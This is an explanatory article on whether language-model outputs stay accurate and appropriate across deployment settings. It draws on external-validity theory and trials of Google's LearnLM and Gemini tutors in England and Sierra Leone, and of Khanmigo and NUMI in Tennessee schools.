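# Whether a language model's outputs stay reliable from one setting to another, in education and other specialised uses

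## What it means for an output to hold up in another setting

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to whatever text a person gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Teachers use them to plan lessons, pupils to get help with homework, and patients to ask about symptoms. Developers test their models before release, and some schools and hospitals run their own trials. Each test takes place in a particular setting, with particular people, questions and instructions, so a school in another country or a clinic with other patients has to work out whether the results still apply there.

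A model's "setting" (or "deployment context") includes who uses it, for what task, in which language, place and institution, with what instructions, and with what help from other people. A change in any of these makes a new setting. For example, a tutoring tool is in a new setting when a school starts letting pupils use it at home with no teacher present.

### One model, many products

The cheapest way to adapt a general model to a particular use is to write instructions for it. A company that sells a maths tutor can start every conversation with instructions, usually hidden from the pupil, to give hints before answers and keep to the syllabus for a certain age. These instructions, along with any examples or documents, make up a domain-specific prompt. The company can also add retrieval, in which software searches a chosen collection, such as the school's textbooks, and adds the passages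 it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Or it can train the model further on examples from the field, which changes the model itself.

The same model behaves differently in different products. A tutoring product may hold back an answer that a general chatbot running on the same model gives in its first line. Even a one-word role in the prompt, such as "teacher" or "student", may shift a model's tone, reasoning and formality, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education.

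Testing a model does not establish that a product built on it is reliable. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats a bare model, the same model with a database attached, a complete application that checks its own citations, and a memo that a lawyer has reviewed as four different objects, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented material because they retrieved from trusted databases. The tools did retrieve from those databases, but nobody had checked how this affected the answers. When Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested two of the leading products, they found invented material in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

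### Correct, and suitable

Suppose a pupil asks for the lowest point on the curve y = x² − 6x + 11. The model differentiates, sets 2x − 6 equal to zero and reports the point (3, 2). The answer and all the working are correct, but the pupil's syllabus doesn't reach calculus for another two years. It teaches completing the square, where the pupil rewrites the curve as y = (x − 3)² + 2 and reads the lowest point from that.

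The reply is accurate because it is correct by the standard that applies in the setting, but it isn't appropriate. A correct output is appropriate if it also suits the person and the purpose in level, tone, length, timing and local practice. The same reply would be both accurate and appropriate for a class two years older. A patient explanation that completes the square but ends at (3, −2) has the opposite fault, because its method and level suit the pupil but its answer is wrong.

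Anyone with an answer key can find the minus sign error, but only someone who knows the class will notice that the calculus is unsuitable for it.

### Four links between the model and the result

A school uses a model's output to help pupils learn to do maths, and a clinic uses it to help patients get the right care. Whether the output achieves this depends on four things: the information the model receives, the output it gives, what the person does with that output, and what happens as a result. Any one of these can go wrong when the setting changes, even if the other three do not.

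The information a model receives is the easiest difference between settings to overlook. Pupils in one school may photograph the whole worksheet, while pupils in another type half the question from memory in their second language. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, tend to contain complete and tidy questions. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes a way to test how much this tidiness matters, by comparing a model's scores on the original questions, on versions rephrased in a standard style, and on versions in the styles of various imagined writers. The standard rephrasing is a control. If scores drop on it, clumsy rewriting may be the cause. A further drop on the imagined writers' versions suggests that the writing style also lowers scores.

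A model's output can vary even when a person would consider the information in the prompt unchanged. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which extra spaces, altered punctuation or a new order of examples changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That was the most extreme result, and it came from models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Lin adds that training models to follow instructions reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The same prompt can also produce a different reply a few months later because the developer has altered the model behind the product.

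A setting also includes the end user, the person who acts on the output. One teacher may check every generated worksheet before handing it out, while another prints it unread. *Reality Check* (2025) says the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they don't account for how people interpret and act on output. A school or firm also can't assume that a human check removes a fixed proportion of errors. According to research on human oversight that Reynolds cites, whether reviewers notice a mistake depends partly on how common mistakes are, how much work the reviewers have and what information comes with the output.

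The consequences of an output also matter. A model that simplifies the material makes a task easier, but Delikoura and colleagues warn that it may also remove the effort through which pupils come to understand the material. Homework marks could then rise while exam results stay flat or fall. The tool would look successful in a trial that measured homework, but a school that cares about the exam would be wrong to rely on that result.

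Testing the links separately and multiplying the results can miss defects in the final output. Reynolds illustrates this with an invented example. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application with retrieval. Both findings are sound. But the application also leaves out a controlling case, one that decides the matter, on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission. One fifth of the final memos are therefore defective, and neither study tested for that defect.

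The multiplication can go wrong even when both studies cover the same drafts. Some made-up numbers illustrate Reynolds's argument. In every 100 drafts, a weaker system produces 28 with an invented citation and 2 with a missing case, while a stronger system produces 2 with an invented citation and 8 with a missing case. Reviewers catch all the invented citations but none of the missing cases. Across both systems, they catch 30 of 40 defects, or 75%. At that rate, 2.5 of the stronger system's 10 defects would survive review. In fact 8 survive, compared with 2 for the weaker system, because the average catch rate doesn't account for the kind of mistake each system makes.

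### How the mix of questions changes the average

Other changes are easier to predict. If a test reports accuracy for each kind of question, we can calculate how a new mix of questions would change the overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is the sum of each kind's accuracy multiplied by its share of the questions.

Say a model gets 95% of routine questions right and 60% of unusual ones. In a setting where routine questions make up 90% of the total:

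0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

Where they make up only half:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The whole 14-point drop comes from the change in the mix of questions, because the model and its accuracy on each kind of question stay the same. A change of mix can also alter which of two models is the better choice. A second model that scores 88% on routine questions and 80% on unusual ones would average 87.2% in the first setting, below the original model, and 84% in the second, above it. The two models tie when about 74% of the questions are routine, so a school choosing between them would need to know its own share of routine questions, and an overall score from elsewhere wouldn't help much.

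Evaluators use this method today. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes a procedure for scoring a model for a planned deployment by reweighting test results to match the mix of cases expected there. The procedure relies on two assumptions, which also apply to the school's arithmetic. The model's results on each kind of case must stay the same in the new setting, and the test must have included every kind of case that occurs there, because otherwise the sum would lack an accuracy figure for the missing kinds.

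### When the right answer changes

The first of those assumptions can fail badly. A pint is about 473 millilitres in the United States and 568 in Britain, so a model that always gives the American figure when asked for the conversion will be right in the United States and wrong in Britain. Because the question and its share of the total are the same in both countries, reweighting the American results cannot reveal the error.

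If local differences of this sort cut accuracy on routine questions from 95% to 85% in the setting where half the questions are routine, average accuracy falls to 72.5%, 19 points below the original 91.5%. Anyone who knew the new mix of questions could have calculated 14 of those points without testing the model there. Finding the other 5 requires marking the model's answers by the local standard.

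More data from the old setting can't correct for differences between it and the new one. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a formula for the error when a model that has learned from one population makes estimates about another. For each group, the formula squares the difference between the model's estimate and the true value in the new population, then weights the result by the group's share of that population. More data from the old population brings the estimates closer to that population's values, so error remains if the true values in the new population are different.

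Rules of conduct, like facts, can vary from place to place, so a refusal that is proper in a company's lobby might be a serious failure at a hospital triage desk. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) reports a small pilot, with 81 samples, of an assistant in the lobby of an international financial-services firm. It warns that airport counters and hospital triage desks may have different rules about what an assistant should handle, and that each would need its own validation.

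### External validity

Social scientists were debating this problem long before language models existed. They use the term "external validity" for how far a result found in one setting holds for other people, tasks and places. Internal validity is whether a study has correctly identified cause and effect among the people it studied. A trial can have high internal validity and still provide little evidence about other people.

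The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach broke a study down into units (usually people), treatments, observations and settings. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, explain the scheme and give their own example about Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families. In it, someone reads that the programme affected reading scores in Memphis in the 1980s and wonders about a somewhat different programme for different children in Dallas. Cronbach's "settings" are narrower than the sense given earlier because he lists people and treatments separately.

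| Cronbach's element | The study in Memphis | The question about Dallas | Counterpart for an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Poor African American children | Poor Hispanic children | The pupils and teachers who use it |
| Treatments | A Head Start programme | A programme with partly overlapping goals | The model version, its instructions and any retrieval |
| Observations | Reading scores | Maths scores | Homework marks, exam scores or teachers' ratings |
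| Settings | Memphis in the 1980s | Dallas, starting tomorrow | The school, the country and the help available |

Everything in the table changes at once between Memphis and Dallas, which is common in practice and makes the inference hard. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, add two elements to Cronbach's list: time, and the mechanism through which a treatment works. They point out that the elements interact, so a finding might hold in a later year or with a new outcome measure, but not with both. They also distinguish between extending a conclusion to the population the sample came from (generalizability) and extending it to a different population (transportability). Taking a tool to a new country is a problem of transportability, which is usually harder.

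*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out mathematically when such a transfer is legitimate. In its simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, estimate a treatment's effect for each age group, and want to know the average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can multiply each age group's effect by that group's share of New York's population and add the results. This calculation has the same form as the sum for routine and unusual questions. Pearl and Bareinboim note that demographers have used it for about a century under the name "standardization".

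Suppose instead that the researchers recorded language skill rather than age, and that skill tends to go with age but has no influence on the treatment's effect. If the two cities have the same age profile and New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles average applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, and skill goes with age in the same way in both cities, the Los Angeles average no longer applies. Reweighting by skill doesn't generally correct it, because New Yorkers at a given skill level tend to be older than people at the same level in Los Angeles, and age shapes the response. The researchers would need the ages themselves. The skill data look alike in both cases, so the researchers can tell whether the Los Angeles average applies only if they know why the cities differ. A school that reweighted a tutoring trial by reading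 level could make the same mistake if the pupils at a given level are eight years old in one country and eleven in the other, and age governs how they respond to the tutor.

Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to list threats to a result because doing so looks prudent, while stating the assumption that would let the result transfer to another setting invites criticism. Stating the assumption is more useful to someone making a decision, because it identifies what they need to check.

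Recent work applies these ideas to language models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to state the population, task, organisation and system version for which they expect a finding to hold, and treats a single study as evidence about one configuration. Reynolds proposes recording five things for every study (the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period) and comparing them one by one before using two studies together in an argument. Lin writes that a result in psychological research may or may not hold across prompts, tasks, model families, model versions and human populations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that every evaluation report name the populations and settings it represents poorly.

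"External validity" doesn't always mean the same thing. In *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, Matteucci and Neumann (2026) define it as the probability that two repetitions of a study, equal in size and under comparable conditions, give similar results. That definition is mainly relevant to how large a test has to be. A study could do very well by it and still mislead a school abroad, because both repetitions would draw on the same range of conditions. The school's question is closer to the one in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026): "Will the test results hold for my setting?"

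Sometimes it is more practical to test a tool in the setting where it will be used than to rely on results from another. Reynolds argues that a law firm can measure the defects in its own reviewed memos and approve a tool for that work without deciding whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general. The approval covers only the kinds of request the firm tested, with the same version of the tool and the same review procedure. If the firm changes the model or the database, it has to test again.

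## Google's tutoring model in English and Sierra Leonean schools

Google has tested its tutoring technology in schools in England and Sierra Leone. In England in 2025, a model called LearnLM drafted chat messages to individual pupils, and a qualified teacher checked every draft before the pupil saw it. In Sierra Leone later that year, pupils used the Gemini app in pairs during maths lessons, without anyone checking its messages first. The results were encouraging in both countries.

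*Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Google announced it was adding Guided Learning, the feature from the Sierra Leone trial, to every classroom on Google Classroom, its online platform for schoolwork. Many schools unlike those in either trial will now have the tool, and they need to know how far the two trials' results apply to them.

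### Supervised chats in England

Eedi is an online maths platform used by hundreds of UK secondary schools. It has more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones that each correspond to a common misconception. A pupil's wrong answer is therefore a good indication of why they made the mistake. LearnLM is a family of models that Google trained further for teaching, and the version in this trial was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

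*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When pupils got the opening question of a unit wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint and the other 74 got a live text chat. The researchers assigned pupils to these groups at random. The platform also randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The same 17 tutors did both jobs. When supervising, they approved, edited or replaced each of LearnLM's drafts until they would have been happy to send the message as their own.

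LearnLM's instructions are a very full example of a domain-specific prompt. They told the model to act as a named maths tutor, to ask one short question at a time, to use British English and British measures, and not to give the answer. They included sample replies for checking understanding, ending a chat and dealing with rudeness. The platform then added:

- the full question and the wrong option the pupil had chosen
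- an explanation of the mistake behind that option
- the worked solution
- the pupil's year group and predicted score on the quiz, with advice on how to pitch the reply

In the researchers' sample prompt, a pupil must evaluate 2r² − 4r when r = −2, and the prompt includes the working, 2 × 4 + 8 = 16. Eedi had already solved the problem and identified what the pupil had misunderstood, so LearnLM did not have to. The researchers acknowledge that this partly explains the model's strong performance. They say the trial offers only limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where questions often have no single answer and no ready list of misconceptions.

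### What the tutors changed

LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts during the trial. Tutors sent 74.4% of them exactly as written and edited or replaced the other 926, typically changing only a few words. Counting drafts with changes of only one or two characters as unedited raises the share to 76.4%. After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts and found nothing harmful and only five factual errors. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. Another gave a pupil's answer as "Certain" when the pupil had chosen "Impossible", and a third contained the word for "triangle" in Chinese characters.

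Nearly all the drafts were accurate, then, as far as the tutors could tell, yet they changed a quarter of them. The researchers sorted the changes by their main purpose:

| Reason for the change | Share of changed drafts | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | 410 | The pupil has the right answer and the draft asks why it is right. The tutor explains briefly instead. |
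| Clarity | 33.6% | 311 | The draft asks what subtracting 0 from 20 means. The tutor asks how many students are in the class. |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | 181 | The tutor replaces a flat "Okay" with "Great". |

All five tutors the researchers interviewed brought up pacing. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood the point and wanted to move on, which frustrated some pupils. Tutors also liked to greet pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because its prompt contained no record of earlier chats.

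Some of these problems may have come from the prompt rather than the model. The prompt asked for "a creative variety of emojis", and the most common tiny edit was to delete or change an emoji. When a pupil knew the answer, the prompt also let LearnLM either return the pupil to the lesson or "dig deeper" in case the pupil was guessing. Many of the pacing edits reversed LearnLM's choice. Rewriting these two lines of the prompt might have noticeably reduced the number of edits.

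### What an approval rate measures

Approval rates are a convenient measure of reliability because tutors generate them as they work, but they depend on the tutors as well as on the drafts. A tutor who dislikes emojis will approve a smaller share of the drafts than one who doesn't mind them, even if the drafts are equally good.

The count of five errors is a minimum, because the tutors' review after the trial covered only the 926 drafts they had changed and would have missed errors in the drafts they had approved. The published error rate of 0.1% divides those five errors by all 3,617 drafts. If the approved drafts had contained errors at the same rate as the changed ones, there would have been about 15 more. The real number of additional errors is probably lower, since tutors presumably corrected most of the errors they noticed, but nobody has checked.

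Checking may also get worse as tutors take on more work. In an informal simulation after the trial, tutors could handle an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM's drafts, compared with 2.3 on their own. The researchers estimate that this cuts the cost of a chat by about 14%, but it also leaves tutors less attention for each draft. At least 12 of the 17 tutors cannot have corrected any of the five errors, and people who almost never find a mistake may stop looking carefully.

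Tutors may also need to step into many chats even if they approve most individual drafts. If they changed each draft with an independent probability of 25.6%, they would leave about 23% of five-draft chats untouched (0.744⁵ ≈ 0.23). The true share is probably higher because edits are likely to cluster in difficult chats. Even so, a pupil using LearnLM without a tutor could expect to see unsuitable messages fairly often.

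*Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford's SCALE education research initiative, concludes that the results suggest AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The trial can't support this, because no pupil received unchecked drafts. Removing the tutors would also have changed the drafts, because when a tutor rewrote a message, the pupil replied to the new version and LearnLM's next draft built on that exchange. Without tutors, a badly paced question would have stayed in the chat and the pupil might have given up.

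### Learning results in England

The researchers looked at three outcomes. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, which are ranges with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome after a mistake | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on retrying the same question | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] |
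| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a written hint at helping pupils correct their mistakes. On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM chat than after a chat with a human tutor alone, but the interval for this difference (−1.4 to +12.4) includes zero. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM chats were better at 93.6%, which is promising but leaves a reasonable chance of no advantage. The comparison is based on only 328 cases with LearnLM and 376 with human tutors.

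The "next topic" test was a single multiple-choice question that the pupil attempted on the same day, so it is weak evidence of what pupils remembered a month later. The trial also couldn't measure the effect of using LearnLM for a whole term, because the same pupil might have LearnLM in one chat and a human tutor in the next. Several tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own chats, the trial would have underestimated the difference between LearnLM and human tutors.

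### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Guided Learning is a feature of the Gemini app that responds to pupils mainly with questions and small steps. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and the evaluation organisation Fab AI, reports a trial of the feature in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The trial ran from 6 October to 5 December 2025 with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classrooms to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths periods. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons.

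Teachers had a much larger role than in England. A day's training showed them how to mention the grade and country in their prompts so that Gemini's replies would suit the pupils. They then planned their own lessons and wrote opening prompts for pupils to type. In the lesson, the teacher introduced the topic and pupils worked in pairs, with one typing and the other taking notes. The teacher helped them as they worked and then led a class discussion. Each school also had a field monitor, who charged the devices and dealt with technical faults.

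Oxford MeasurEd, an assessment consultancy, wrote the maths tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Pupils in the Guided Learning classes finished 0.258 SD ahead, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The estimate is adjusted for pupils' starting scores, which is normal practice and matters here because the Guided Learning classes began about 0.17 SD behind. Without that adjustment, the estimate is 0.216 SD and is not statistically significant.

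*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) presents the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This conversion is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which works out at roughly 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The same gain would amount to less time in a country where pupils usually progress faster, so the figure in standard deviations is more useful to schools elsewhere.

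### Which pupils gained

The effect was larger for pupils who started out stronger in maths. It was 0.25 SD for a pupil with an average starting score, and it rose by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting score. A pupil who began one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and one who began one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. If the pattern held in another school where the average pupil was half an SD weaker, the expected gain would be about 0.15 SD, or two fifths less, even if Gemini's messages were just as good.

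The difference between grades was larger still. The estimated effect was +0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7. Only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in grade 7, so this difference could be partly due to chance. But the two grades were in the same schools, their teachers had the same training, and they sat the same tests. If the tool really did help grade 8 but not grade 7, a school in another country has even less reason to expect the average result.

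Teachers' comments suggest some reasons why the tool might not suit everyone. In four focus groups of four or five teachers each, 11 teachers said pupils had trouble with reading and writing. Some pupils miscopied the question from the board, so Gemini received the wrong question. Three teachers said its replies were too long for pupils to follow, and one teacher had to explain to puzzled pupils that "Exactly!" was praise. Five said pairs of pupils on different tablets got different examples, which made it harder to teach the class as a whole, and two said Gemini strayed into topics outside the lesson.

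The test results don't entirely match these comments. Pupils who scored lower on a reading test before the trial did not gain measurably less from Guided Learning. Working in pairs may have helped them, since nine teachers said they paired stronger pupils with weaker ones. If so, a weak reader using the same app alone at home could find it much harder.

### What the transcripts show

The researchers collected all 113,344 messages that pupils and Gemini exchanged. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified 76.4% of Gemini's messages as questions that led pupils through a problem and 2.1% as direct solutions. These figures suggest that Guided Learning mostly avoided handing out answers, as Google designed it to do.

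A question that guides a pupil towards a wrong answer would still count as guidance, so the guidance figures don't show whether the maths was right. Neither the main report nor its appendices include an audit of mathematical errors. If about half the messages in the Sierra Leonean trial came from Gemini, it would have made roughly 80 errors at the rate found in England, or about 800 at ten times that rate, and the published results don't show which is closer.

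The model also changed during the trial, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro after about six weeks, because Google updated the app on 18 November and the researchers wanted the trial to reflect ordinary use. The share of guiding questions rose from 64% in the first week to 79% in the week before the update, stayed at 80% to 81% for the next two weeks, and fell to 74% in the final week. There was no obvious jump after the update, but topics and pupils' habits were changing too, and these categories wouldn't reveal a change in accuracy. Because pupils used both models, the learning gain can't be credited to either one alone.

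### Why two good results don't show that the outputs transferred

It is tempting to read the trials as evidence that Google's tutor works in a rich country and then again in a poor one. But almost everything changed between them:

| | England | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LearnLM, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| What the model received | The question, the pupil's mistake and an explanation of it | Prompts from teachers and whatever pupils typed |
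| Checking | A tutor approved every message | No check before pupils saw the message |
| Teacher's role | Remote tutor in a text chat | Planned and led the lesson, and helped pairs |
| Pupils and devices | One pupil in each chat | Usually two pupils sharing a tablet or computer |
| Compared with | Written hints, or a human tutor alone | Ordinary maths lessons |
| Measure of learning | Next questions on Eedi | Separate tests before and after |
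| Measure of the messages | Tutors' approvals, edits and errors | Type of message, sorted by a model |

The last row matters most for judging the outputs. The researchers in England measured whether the messages contained errors and whether tutors would send them, while those in Sierra Leone classified the messages by type. Without a common measure, we can't say whether the messages were more accurate in one country than in the other.

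Test scores don't measure the quality of Gemini's outputs separately, because they reflect the whole lesson. Pupils in Sierra Leone could have learned more because Gemini's explanations were good, because they worked in pairs, or because their teachers prepared more carefully. Many were also excited to use the tablets, and teachers described children rushing to class. The control classes had none of these things. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the intervention as a combination of lesson structure, teachers, classmates and AI, and calls the teachers' contribution essential.

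Good results could even have hidden a fall in quality. If Gemini's messages were less suitable in Sierra Leone because many pupils read poorly, but teachers noticed and explained the difficult parts, scores would still go up. Pupils at a school that then used the app for homework would get the unsuitable messages without the explanations. It is hard to judge this risk from the English schools, where only 2% to 11% of pupils spoke English as an additional language.

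A direct test of transfer would be cheaper than another full trial. Teachers could mark a random sample of the Sierra Leonean messages for mathematical errors and say whether they would have sent each one, using the same criteria as the English tutors. This would show whether the messages differed from the English ones, but not why.

Google helped to run both trials of its own product, working with Eedi in England and Fab AI in Sierra Leone. The Sierra Leone trial has stronger safeguards because the researchers registered their plan in advance and Oxford MeasurEd handled the tests, while the English results come from questions on Eedi's own platform. However, the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record planned trials, lists the Sierra Leone data as not publicly available, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis or check the transcripts for errors.

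### Later trials

More trials are under way, but no learning results from them had been published by early December 2026. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) describes a maths trial in about 100 classrooms at Indian schools in the City Montessori School network. It follows the Sierra Leonean design fairly closely, with teachers leading the lessons, but pupils work on Chromebooks and use Gemini in four or five of their nine weekly maths lessons.

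Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* (2026) includes the early finding that Indian pupils sought understanding rather than quick answers in nearly three out of four conversations. The figure in Sierra Leone was 91.4%. The two groups of pupils may really differ, but the Sierra Leonean figure gives longer conversations more weight, and Google doesn't say whether the Indian one does. The Sierra Leonean figure was also only 68% in the first week, so pupils may need time to get used to the tool.

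A second Indian trial covers physics and chemistry. In an analysis plan with a very similar title, Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman expect about 9,000 pupils in 240 classrooms, some as young as 10. The trial is large enough to detect an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations, and it will test whether weaker pupils benefit. The plan includes test scores and hours of use but no check on the accuracy of Gemini's messages.

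In England, Eedi announced a larger trial with Google DeepMind in *Launched* in April 2026, with 1,525 pupils in 10 schools. The trial uses an outside test, STAR Maths, which fixes one weakness of the first trial. It also compares two versions of the AI tutor. The first receives the question and the likely misconception. The second also receives the pupil's past performance, earlier misconceptions and position in the curriculum (Brazão, 2026, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*). A human tutor still reviews every message in both versions, so the trial won't show how well the AI tutors without review.

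The trial most relevant to unsupervised use is planned for 2027. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, the research company Verian will test Guided Learning for maths homework with Year 9 pupils in up to 51 English schools. Pupils will use it for six weeks and then take a test in class, and Verian will compare them with pupils who have the usual homework support. The pupils will be about the same age as those in the first English trial, but they will use the tool used in Sierra Leone, without a tutor approving its messages or a teacher leading the lesson.

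## AI tutors in American schools and in universities: use and results

In both of Google's trials, the platform or the teachers made sure that pupils used the tutor. In England the platform opened a chat when a pupil got a question wrong, and in Sierra Leone teachers planned whole lessons around Gemini. Schools and universities that buy an AI tutor often only give students access and leave them to decide when to ask for help.

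Five studies published in 2026 followed AI tutors in American middle schools (for pupils aged about 11 to 14) and in two universities. Their results range from a gain of 0.21 standard deviations to a loss of 0.37. Much of the difference seems to come from how students used the tools. The studies provide far less evidence about whether the tools' replies were accurate or appropriate.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

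Khan Academy, a non-profit website with maths exercises and videos, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. Khanmigo replies with hints and questions and is set up not to give answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the website and the tutor together in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years.

The pupils were behind in maths and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before, and in 14 of the 18 schools they used at least some other maths software without a chatbot.

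Pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Over two years, they gained an average of about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) a year more than the other grades on a standard maths test. This average is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. In the second year, when pupils practised more, the difference was 0.08 SD, which is significant at that level.

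Practice alone could explain gains of this size. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which linked each hour of practice to a gain of 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. Pupils in the trial averaged 10.8 hours in the second year:

10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

The measured gain of 0.084 SD lies between these figures, so practice alone could explain it, though Khanmigo may still have contributed. The earlier research also found that weaker pupils gained less per hour, and everyone in the trial was behind in maths, so practice alone might have achieved less than these figures suggest.

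*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) states in its subtitle that the study found "no extra benefits from AI". The researchers found none, but no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so they could not directly test whether the AI added any benefit.

### What pupils asked Khanmigo

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils to records of the exercises they were doing. Almost all the pupils (96%) had messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Few of the messages were questions about maths:

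| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| A question about the maths, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort message, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Replies that give only an answer are hard to interpret. Khanmigo's tutoring includes many short questions, so a pupil who replies "48" may be responding exactly as intended.

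The researchers measured learning and sorted the pupils' messages, but did not check whether Khanmigo's replies were correct or suitable. This makes it harder to say why pupils used it so little. Oreopoulos and Low mainly blame habit, low motivation and a reluctance to seek help. That is plausible, but some pupils might also have stopped asking after two or three confusing replies, and the usage record would look much the same. Teachers could help separate these explanations by reviewing each pupil's first few conversations to see whether those who received poor replies were more likely to give up.

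### Two readings of the same gain

Sal Khan, the founder and chief executive of Khan Academy, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the programme's real impact was 0.14 standard deviations, a larger figure from the same paper. He describes this as the gain among pupils who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year.

Oreopoulos and Low calculated the figure differently. Their estimate of 0.084 SD covers everyone who had been placed in the sessions, including pupils who had since caught up and left. On average, pupils in the chosen grades were enrolled for about 61% of the second year. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14 SD, the expected gain from a full year of sessions if pupils kept no benefit after leaving. If they kept some, 0.14 is too high.

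The researchers avoided comparing only the pupils who stayed, because pupils left the sessions once they improved. If the programme worked, those still enrolled would tend to be the ones it had helped least.

Khan is right that the comparison was demanding, since most of the other grades also had maths software. A district could reasonably use 0.14 SD as a rough guide for pupils who attend all year and 0.08 SD for everyone it enrols. But the larger figure is not stronger evidence, because the division enlarges the uncertainty along with the effect. Neither figure measures what Khanmigo added. Khan also writes that the paper attributes the low use to pupils' behaviour and the interface, not to any limitation in what Khanmigo could do. The trial can't rule out such a limitation, because nobody checked Khanmigo's replies.

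### NUMI, a tutor that steps in after mistakes

A second trial in Hamilton County did isolate the effect of the AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school pupils who spent a maths period on NUMI, a practice website, in spring 2026. All the pupils had videos, exercises, feedback and worked solutions. As each pupil logged in, the website randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI tutor.

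This tutor appeared beside the exercise and prompted pupils to use it. After a mistake, it guided them through the problem step by step and avoided giving the answer. The website also randomly assigned some pupils to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. The researchers expected the rule to give pupils a reason to use the tutor properly, because copying one answer wouldn't help with the next question.

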